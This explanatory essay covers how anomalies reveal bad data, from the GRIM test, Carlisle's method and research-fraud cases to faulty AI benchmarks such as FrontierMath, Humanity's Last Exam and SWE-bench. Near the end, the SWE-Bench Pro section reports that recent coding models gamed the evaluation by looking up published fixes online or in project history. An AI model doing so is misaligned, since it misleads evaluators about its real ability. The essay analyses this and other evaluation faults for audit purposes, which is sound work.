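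The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a materials scientist, lists further warning signs. Few companies study such a wide range of materials, from metal alloys to biological ones. The paper also measured the novelty of them all on a single scale, which would be very hard to do. Almost every comparison produced a clear, significant result. Even a round of layoffs fitted the theory, because the firm had mostly dismissed scientists who were bad at judging the AI's suggestions. The blogger wrote this after MIT had disowned the paper, so some of the signs may look more obvious than they were at the time. But Robert Palgrave, a critic of earlier work on AI and materials discovery, was skeptical when the paper first came out, mostly because a material's novelty is hard to define.

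MIT announced on May 16, 2025 that it had asked for the paper's withdrawal. In its statement, *Assuring an accurate research record*, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Corning and 3M told the reporters Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. The reporters also compared drafts of the paper and found that the number of research teams had fallen from 421 to 221 in five months.

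When the blogger first read about the study in the press, the results seemed "unsurprising", so an audit of effect size alone might have passed the headline gain of 44%. The results were extreme mainly in how neatly they agreed. As with a claimed age, the most useful question was whether anyone could trace them to a real source.

### The GRIM test

Sometimes a paper's own numbers can reveal an error. The GRIM test (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means) checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is arithmetically possible. In an example from *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016), 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports their average as 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number, but a total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers can produce 5.19.

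With two decimal places, the test works only on small samples. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so the test would catch a randomly mistyped ending about 72% of the time. With 75 people it would catch about 25%, and with 100 or more it would catch almost nothing. More decimal places let the test work on larger samples. A percentage given to one decimal place is a proportion given to three, so the test can check it for samples of up to 1,000, which would cover many AI benchmarks.

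Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles and found 71 they could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible average, and 16 had substantial problems. They requested the data behind the 21 more serious cases and received it, or enough detail to check, in nine. All nine contained real errors. The causes they could identify were ordinary, such as a wrong sample size, missing answers, or a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells. These nine may not be typical, since an author with something to hide would be less likely to share data.

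A failed test can also be the checker's mistake. If each person in the example had answered three questions, the average would cover 84 answers instead of 28, and a total of 436 would give an average that rounds to the "impossible" 5.19. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes such a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell sexual arousal in women. A critic found impossible averages. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those averages possible.

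Passing the test doesn't prove honesty either, because anyone who invents a full set of whole-number answers and averages them correctly will pass.

Other numbers in the same paper can help distinguish a typing error from something worse. Suppose two groups of 44 people have averages of 5.36 and 4.77, and the author types 5.63 for the first. The GRIM test would flag 5.63 as impossible. The paper's t statistic, which measures the difference between the groups relative to its uncertainty, would still be the correct 2.31, whereas the mistyped average implies 3.36. That mismatch points to a typing error. If the statistic instead matched the impossible average, Brown and Heathers think the authors would have more to explain.

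### Carlisle's method

John Carlisle, a British anesthetist, developed a check for trials that assign patients to groups at random. Before treatment, the groups should differ only by chance in characteristics such as age, height and weight. Groups that differ too much are suspicious, but so are groups that are too alike, because people who invent data may underestimate how much groups vary by chance.

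Suppose a trial has two groups of 50 patients, whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. The difference between the groups' average ages then has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2 years, so the averages should fall within 0.1 years of each other only about 4% of the time. One such match means little, but the probability of five unrelated characteristics all matching this closely, relative to their spreads, is 0.04⁵, or about one in 10 million. A gap of 8 years in average age is also unlikely, and would occur by chance about once in 16,000 trials.

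Carlisle (2017), in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, applied the method to 5,087 trials from eight medical journals. He calculated a p-value for each trial. Values near 0 or 1 meant that the trial's groups were unusually alike or unusually different. By chance alone, 10% of trials should fall within 0.05 of either end. The figure was 15.2% (763 of 5,015) for unretracted trials and 43% for retracted ones.

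So chance would produce about 500 of those 763 flags even if every trial were sound. A stricter threshold of one in 10,000 flagged 82 unretracted trials, when chance should flag about one at most. But it caught only 8 of the 72 retracted trials, and seven of those were by a single researcher, Yoshitaka Fujii.

Error or legitimate trial design can still explain a result after chance is ruled out. Researchers sometimes deliberately balance trial groups by age or sex, which makes the groups more alike than chance would. Characteristics such as height and weight are also related, so multiplying their probabilities exaggerates the evidence. If all five characteristics in the example were perfectly correlated, the chance of five matches would be 4% instead of one in 10 million.

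A labeling mistake can have an even bigger effect. Suppose the standard error of each average in the example trial (1.4 years) is mislabeled as the standard deviation (actually 10 years). An ordinary 2-year gap between the groups would then seem to have a probability below one in 100 billion. Carlisle found 43 unretracted trials with probabilities below one in a million billion. He concluded that their data could not be correct, but that alone does not show what went wrong. A forger who used a computer to generate patients and split them at random would pass the check.

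The number of extreme p-values also depends on how they are calculated. In *Calculating the probability of random sampling for continuous variables*, Carlisle, Dexter and colleagues reanalyzed Fujii's data by simulation and got 12 p-values below 0.00001 instead of 24. The overall pattern was still extremely unlikely to have come from real observations.

### From an anomaly to a finding of fraud

An anomaly can show that data did not arise in the way a paper describes, but fraud also requires intent, and the evidence for that usually comes from outside the data. Carlisle's analysis could not distinguish misconduct from sloppiness, as Retraction Watch (2017) noted, so its proper use is to help editors choose which trials to investigate. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley et al., 2024) describes how the journal *Anaesthesia* used it this way for about a year, checking the trials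 it received for groups that were too similar or too different and for implausible or impossible results.

Such investigations can have large consequences. Fujii lost his university post and journals retracted 183 of his papers, according to the Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials*. The method also flagged trials by a group led by the surgeon Mario Schietroma, whose results differed markedly from other researchers' results. The World Health Organization had relied on the group's work for its advice on giving patients extra oxygen around surgery, and later revised that advice.

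LaCour denied inventing his data but said he could not prove it because the original data had been destroyed. But Bartlett (2015), in *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour*, reports that LaCour admitted claiming $793,000 in research grants that did not exist. He also appears to have forged an email and made up the survey firm's representative.

Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that his data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them, after the company tried to withdraw. That account is hard to reconcile with the denials from Corning and 3M. In January 2025, Corning filed a complaint over the domain corningresearch.com. Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it, and it could have made emails or web pages look like Corning's. MIT referred to misconduct in its statement, but privacy rules prevent the university from disclosing what its review found.

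## FrontierMath and the puzzle tests: low scores from faulty questions

A wrong answer key usually makes a score too low. Models that solve a problem correctly get no credit, so the problem looks too hard for AI. In June 2026 the research organization Epoch AI finished an audit of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, in which it corrected or removed 42% of the problems.

### How FrontierMath works

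*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark of the same name, which Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. The problems had to be new and unpublished, and a typical one takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check, such as a large whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. They also checked that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics.

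The problems come in four tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the scoring rules. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing. The model can use up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each problem, but once it reaches 660,000 it has to submit.

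FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so a correct derivation gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. The protection against guessing makes this worse. Some models would match a wrong key by luck on a multiple-choice question, but a model has almost no chance of matching a wrong 20-digit number on FrontierMath unless it makes the same mistake as the problem's author.

### From 1 in 20 to 42%

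When FrontierMath came out, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the original estimate at 7%, counting fatal ambiguities as well as mistakes in the answer key or the checking script. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, but it assumed a rate of 10% to be conservative.

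In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. It believed most flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. It released v2 of the benchmark on June 12.

| Part of the benchmark | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
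| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

If the first subsample was as faulty as the whole benchmark turned out to be, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight of the bad problems. This is plausible for problems that take a specialist days, because a reviewer can agree with the argument and still miss a dropped factor of two in the final number. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical".

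Even the published sample problems got little scrutiny. The first, about a conjecture by Emil Artin, had a nonsensical formula in its statement for about four months before a reader reported it.

The models of 2024 couldn't help much to check the answer key either. The best of them solved under 2% of the problems, so when a model disagreed with the key, it was nearly always wrong. By 2026, a strong model's disagreement was real evidence against the key.

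But this kind of review can introduce its own bias. If the reviewing models mainly flag problems where their answer differs from the key, they will find keys that mark correct answers wrong but miss keys that mark wrong answers correct. Corrections would then tend to raise scores. Human reviewers can reject a bad flag, but they won't necessarily check unflagged problems.

### Scores before and after the audit

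OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives scores for six models on the original problems. The last row of the table shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led on the corrected version in June 2026, according to Epoch AI.

| Model | Version of the test | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | original | 52.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | original | 51.7% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 50.0% | 38.0% |
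| GPT-5.4 | original | 47.6% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | original | 43.8% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | original | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 87% | 88% |

Epoch AI found that scores rose for all models with the corrected problems but the rankings stayed similar. We would expect this if no model had solved the faulty problems. When 40% of the problems are unsolvable, each model scores 60% of what it would on the sound ones, so the gaps between models shrink but their order doesn't change.

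Fable 5 was a new model, so its lead over the older scores reflects both a better model and a better test. Correcting the problems alone could plausibly have raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score on Tiers 1–3 most of the way from 52.4% to Fable 5's 87%. This is a rough estimate, assuming that GPT-5.5 Pro solved none of the faulty problems. If a third of the problems were faulty, it solved 79% of the sound ones. If every problem that Epoch AI later changed or removed (43% of those tiers) was unsolvable, it solved 91% of the rest. The second figure is probably too high, since Fable 5 took first place with 87%.

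In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4. On corrected problems, a score that high is also evidence that the answer key is mostly right, because a model that solves the problems without access to the answers can't match 98% of the key if many of its answers are still wrong. On the original Tier 4, where Epoch AI later changed or removed 38% of the problems, the same score would have suggested leaked answers.

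Leaks were a reasonable worry, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has most of the solutions. Epoch AI withholds some solutions as a check. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a leak should have raised the score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, both on Tiers 1–3 and on Tier 4.

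In the same test, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

An earlier dispute over FrontierMath scores had other causes. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%, but Epoch AI measured about 10% when it tested the public release in April 2025. For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI measured 11%. OpenAI had given its models far more reasoning time than users could get, and it may also have used a stronger harness and a different subset of problems. It also released a different version of o3 from the one it had tested in December. Faulty problems would have lowered both organizations' scores, so they can't explain much of the gap.

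### Why faulty questions dominate the unsolved ones

Suppose that a share b of a benchmark's questions are broken, so that no model ever solves them, and that a model solves a share s of the sound ones. The unsolved questions then consist of all the broken ones, b, and the sound ones that the model missed, (1 − b)(1 − s). This gives:

share of unsolved questions that are broken = b / [ b + (1 − b)(1 − s) ]

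The table applies the formula to 1,000 questions, of which 100 are broken.

| Sound questions solved | Overall score | Sound but unsolved | Broken | Share of unsolved questions that are broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 81% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 99% | 89% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

As models learn to solve the sound questions, faulty ones make up a larger share of those left unsolved, much as Newman described false ages making up a larger share of records at the oldest ages.

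The expression in square brackets is the fraction of questions the model got wrong. An auditor can therefore divide the estimated fraction of broken questions by it, without knowing s. If a model scores 81% on a test with 10% broken questions, those questions account for 10/19, or 53%, of its wrong answers.

So the better the models get, the less we can learn about them from their remaining failures. In the last row, a researcher looking for the limits of AI would find mostly typing errors in the questions. An audit also takes less work, because someone who checked only the 109 unsolved questions would find all 100 broken ones.

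The formula overestimates the share if models sometimes solve broken questions, which they can do by working out what the author meant. The Artin problem's author thought that models had basically understood it despite its nonsensical formula. An audit of only the unsolved questions would miss such cases, along with any where a model makes the same mistake as the author.

### Epoch AI's estimate of what was within reach

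In October 2025 Epoch AI tried to estimate how much of FrontierMath the models of the time could solve at all. It made 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% across all 32, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch AI guessed that the total would level off below 50%.

It then pooled these with its other results, 127 runs of various models in all. Across those runs, the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, at least once. Epoch AI estimated that with more runs this share would level off below 70%. It attributed 10 points of the remaining 30 to errors in the problems and concluded that the models probably couldn't solve the other 20% of problems.

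The audit raises the estimated share of sound problems that the models had collectively solved. If a third of the 290 problems were broken and unsolvable, about 97 of the 125 problems that no run had solved (77%) were broken, and the models had solved about 85% of the sound ones. With Epoch AI's assumed error rate of 10%, they would have solved 63% of the sound problems.

Epoch AI also drew ten problems at random from those that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none of them. About eight of the ten were probably broken, so the result was weaker evidence that the problems were beyond GPT-5 than it seemed at the time. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong however many attempts the model gets.

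The estimate was wrong about how many of the missing points came from difficult problems and how many from faulty ones. Errors in a third of the problems would account for all 30 missing points. Fable 5's 87% doesn't directly contradict the estimate, which was about older models.

Epoch AI had also suggested interpreting future gains as better reliability if they came from problems that some model had already solved, and as a meaningful advance in capability if they came from problems that no model had solved. With the corrected version, a model may also solve a problem for the first time because someone corrected the problem's reference answer.

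### Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath aimed to pose hard problems, but some of them contain mistakes. Some benchmarks also use AI models to choose their questions, which can raise the share of faulty ones from the start.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI assembled from contributors around the world. A question could go to human reviewers only if leading models failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers.

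This filter removes easy questions, but a question with a wrong answer almost always gets through, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had wrong answers. If all of them passed, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 survivors. The enrichment formula applies here too, with the filter taking the place of the improving models. The organizers also offered $500,000 in prizes, and a contributor whose question was too easy could keep changing it until the models failed. They might fail because the question had become harder or because it no longer made sense.

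The human reviewers then had to find the errors, but their instructions did not require them to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions with an AI agent that searches the literature, and had human experts check a sample. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) estimates that published research directly contradicts 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that only a few atoms of it have ever existed, each for a fraction of a second, and that chemists expect it to be a solid and not especially inert.

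A paper that contradicts an official answer doesn't prove it wrong, since papers have errors too. The exam's organizers reported that, in their own review, experts disagreed with the official answer on about 15% of the public questions, and on about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. Even if only 15% of the answers are wrong, the formula implies that 60% of the apparent mistakes of a model scoring 75% are on faulty questions.

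*HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, repaired those it could and set aside 689 as uncertain. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the repaired version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. The organizers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. The best score in the original paper was 8%, but the two scores can't be compared directly because both the models and the questions changed.

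The filter also affects how to interpret the early scores. If organizers keep only the questions that certain models fail, those models will score near zero regardless of their ability. The 8% was a fair baseline for measuring later progress, but a poor measure of how much expert knowledge the models of early 2025 had.

Several organizations now do this kind of checking regularly. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an initiative to audit AI benchmarks and publish information on their quality (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

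### The Illusion of Thinking

A test with a perfect answer key can still contain impossible tasks. In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer). The researchers used four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step, gave each model 25 attempts at each size, and checked every move with a simulator.

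One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Another was a river crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two involved jumping checkers and rearranging stacked blocks.

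On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but past a certain size every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of output allowance left. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning.

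Alex Lawsen, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with Anthropic's Claude Opus. Its strongest point was that the models had scored zero on river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. The Apple team had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, and mathematicians had already proved that a boat of that size can take at most five pairs across.

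Lawsen also objected that the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles need more moves than a model can write down. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the main models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. The table uses an estimate of about 10 tokens a move. Its last column shows how often a model would finish without a mistake if it got each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Chance of a perfect solution |
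|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | about 300 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 330,000 | practically zero |

With 13 or more disks, the limit alone makes a full answer impossible. With fewer disks, a score that counts only perfect solutions can fall from near 100% to near zero while accuracy on each move stays the same, so a sudden drop in the score doesn't necessarily mean a sudden drop in ability.

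When Lawsen asked models for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, they wrote a correct one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program appears in many textbooks and the Apple team had tested whether models could carry out the steps themselves. Lawsen later explained that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but the proof that the larger river crossings are impossible doesn't depend on it.

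*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two disputed puzzles. To get around the output limit, the team had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and also tried having two models work together. The models still struggled at around eight disks. Solving eight disks takes 255 moves, and a list that long fits easily within the limit, so at least some of the failures the Apple team reported were real.

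On the river crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the team used only solvable ones. Those large puzzles are easy, though, because any solvable puzzle with more than five pairs needs a boat that holds at least four people. With a boat that size, two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and these steps repeat until everyone is over. The impossible puzzles and the output limit also can't explain the Apple team's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with just three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

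## SWE-bench: broken tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, runs automated tests on a model's code rather than comparing it with an answer key, because programmers can fix the same bug in many ways. OpenAI found that some of these tests reject correct code, which lowers scores, and that models have memorized some of the original fixes, which raises scores. Both problems can affect the same task.

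### How a repaired bug becomes a task

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and draws on 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. When a user reports a bug, a programmer may write a fix and new tests, and the project adopts both. Each SWE-bench task gives the model the text of the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, but not the programmer's fix (the "gold patch") or the tests.

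The model's code then has to pass two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other already passes on the old code and checks that the model hasn't broken anything else. A model that fails any test in either set gets no credit for the task.

The original programmers wrote many of these tests to check one fix, and they had no reason to make the tests work on code by someone who had never seen that fix.

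In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the bad tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 for SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) called it one of the best public tests of coding agents, though limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

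### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. OpenAI ran its model o3 on the tasks 64 times and selected 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers independently reviewed each of these, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

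The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests enforced details of the original fix that the description didn't require. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other faults.

These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks in this audit.

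The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. Tests that reject correct code are an obvious cause of such trouble, so choosing tasks this way raised the share of faulty ones, just as faulty problems are overrepresented among FrontierMath's unsolved problems. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks were unsolvable, no model could score above 41%, but the best models were scoring about twice that.

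The 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently probably include few tests that reject correct code, since o3's code kept passing them. These tasks are more likely to have tests so weak that wrong code passes. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such tasks by having a model write additional tests. They ran these tests on both the gold patch and the fixes that coding agents had submitted, and examined any difference by hand.

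In one task, a function that fits curves to data had to handle missing values. The original test covered only the case where both inputs were missing values in the same places. One agent's fix passed that test but crashed when values were missing from just one input.

Yu and colleagues found tests that were too weak in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, and defects in the software that reads the test results. Together, these faults let 169 wrong fixes pass, and correcting them changed the rank of 24.4% of leaderboard entries. If none of the 26 tasks are among OpenAI's 82, at least 108 tasks (22%) have some serious fault.

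### A test that rejects correct code

One of OpenAI's examples comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its pyreverse tool draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which programmers use to state what kind of data a variable should hold. For the code `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

The programmer who fixed this bug wrote a new function called `get_annotation`. The bug report doesn't mention that function, but one of the hidden test files starts by importing it. A model could produce correct diagrams with a function called `read_type_hint`, or without adding any function. Python would then fail to import `get_annotation` and stop before running any of the file's tests. The model would get no credit even though it had fixed the bug.

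A stronger model could even do worse than a weaker one here, if it found a neater solution that didn't need a separate function.

In another example, from the mathematics library SymPy, a programmer fixed three problems with one function in a single change. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the problem described but failed the tests for the other two.

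### Success on nearly impossible tasks

A model that has never seen the original fix should rarely pass tests like these. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

GPT-5.2's written reasoning on one of them shows how. The task concerns Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests require a new option, `edit_only`, that isn't explicitly requested in the description. GPT-5.2 wrote, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It noted that it was working on a development version of Django 4.1, concluded that the option might not exist yet, and decided to add it. It also wrote that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

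Django did introduce `edit_only` in version 4.1, so GPT-5.2 was remembering a change made after the date of the code it was given. This is contamination, because the score is supposed to measure whether a model can work out a fix. Using that knowledge isn't cheating, though, and an experienced Django developer might remember the same change.

One such success could be a lucky guess, but 31 are hard to explain that way. Suppose a model with no memory of the fixes had a 10% chance of guessing the missing details in each of the 82 faulty tasks. It would solve about eight on average and would almost never solve 31. To average 31, it would need a nearly 40% chance of guessing right on each task.

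The reviewers may also have been too pessimistic about some tasks. A good programmer can sometimes infer a name from conventions in nearby code, and o3 may have solved some of the 138 tasks in a few of its 64 runs. So the 31 successes are good evidence that GPT-5.2 remembered some fixes, but they don't show that it remembered all 31.

If the 82 tasks that the audit found faulty were truly unsolvable, no model could score above 83.6%. Steel.dev, which compiles scores from various sources, lists 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 93.9% for Claude Mythos. On the same 500 tasks, 93.9% would mean that Mythos solved at least 51 of the 82. It may have remembered the fixes or inferred what the tests required, or the reviewers may have misjudged some tasks. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it is a good reason to read the transcripts for those 82 tasks first.

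### What the recall tests establish

OpenAI next tested whether models could recite the answers. It had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's description, gold patch and tests, and could vary its questions over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much the responses revealed about the task beyond what the questions contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked too much itself.

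All three models reproduced details of some tasks. The published examples are not equally convincing, though:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task's identification number. It described the bug, which let usernames end with an invisible line break, and gave the corrected code.
- **GPT-5.2** received part of a bug report about a login function that queried the database even when there was no username. Any programmer could have guessed that the fix would check for a missing username. But the real fix also checks for a missing password, and GPT-5.2 reproduced that line exactly.
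- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The fix had deleted those lines, so they were already in the project before anyone wrote it. Opus could have learned them from an ordinary old copy of Astropy, and the question had already told it which behavior the fix removed.

The Opus example therefore shows a detailed memory of the project, but it is weaker evidence that Opus had seen the fix. The Gemini and GPT-5.2 examples are hard to explain unless those models had seen the answers in some form.

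Once a project adopts a fix, the fix becomes part of later versions of the code, and the release notes may describe it. So a model developer could remove every copy of SWE-bench from its training data and still train on many of the answers.

These tests establish exposure, but they don't show how much it raised any model's score. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model could recall. A model that can recite a fix might have solved the task without having seen it, particularly if the bug was simple. A model might also fail to recite a fix when prompted but still recognize it when given the code. None of the three models was a reasoning model, the kind that usually competes for the top scores.

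To measure the inflation directly, researchers would need two versions of a model that differ only in whether they had seen the fixes. Without that comparison, the best available estimate for GPT-5.2 is a rough 6.2 percentage points, which is what the 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth. The true inflation is smaller if GPT-5.2 solved some of those tasks without remembering the fixes, and larger if memory also helped it with ordinary tasks.

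OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training, and no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world ability. Its evidence supports retiring the benchmark, but not so strong a claim about the gains. OpenAI also had a commercial interest, since a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, held the record of 80.9%. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check against the public code, and they include evidence against its own model.

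### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic. In the recall tests, models showed fewer and milder signs of exposure to SWE-Bench Pro, and none could reproduce a complete gold patch.

Scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro then reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. OpenAI audited those tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

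In the first review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them judge whether a missing detail could be inferred. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. In the second review, five experienced engineers judged each task, forming an opinion from the description, tests and gold patch before looking at the filter's analysis.

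| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, agents and a researcher | SWE-Bench Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the reviewed tasks | 59% | 70% | 87% |
| Share of the benchmark | 16% | 27% | 34% |

OpenAI combined the two results into an estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The agents and engineers also disagreed about what was wrong. The agents' categories overlapped with the engineers' judgments in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often found several faults in one task. They differed most over tests that were too weak, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in only 4.1%.

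OpenAI interprets this as a sign that the agents were conservative. The engineers may also have been too ready to find faults, because they reviewed only tasks that the filter had already flagged. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers called an ordinary task broken and how many broken tasks the filter missed among the other 445.

A top score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. The best model passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests could explain up to 69 of those. The other 36 or more could be due to good guesses, remembered fixes, mistakes by the engineers, or something else. The agents counted fewer broken tasks, but their count still leaves at least 26 successes to explain.

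But broken tasks can't explain most of the rise from 23.3%, because the tests stayed the same. Most of the rise must come from something that changed, such as the models' ability, their exposure to the answers or the harness.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined transcripts for Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, and found that recent models often looked up the published fix on the web or in the project's history. Their scores dropped sharply when Jain's team blocked both. The scores still stayed far above 23.3%, so much of the rise from that figure seems to be real or to come from faults that blocking didn't remove.

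OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after the audit. It now favors benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, because bug reports and tests from real projects often don't form a self-contained task. The hidden tests were reasonable for their original purpose, since the programmers who wrote them could discuss the details with each other.

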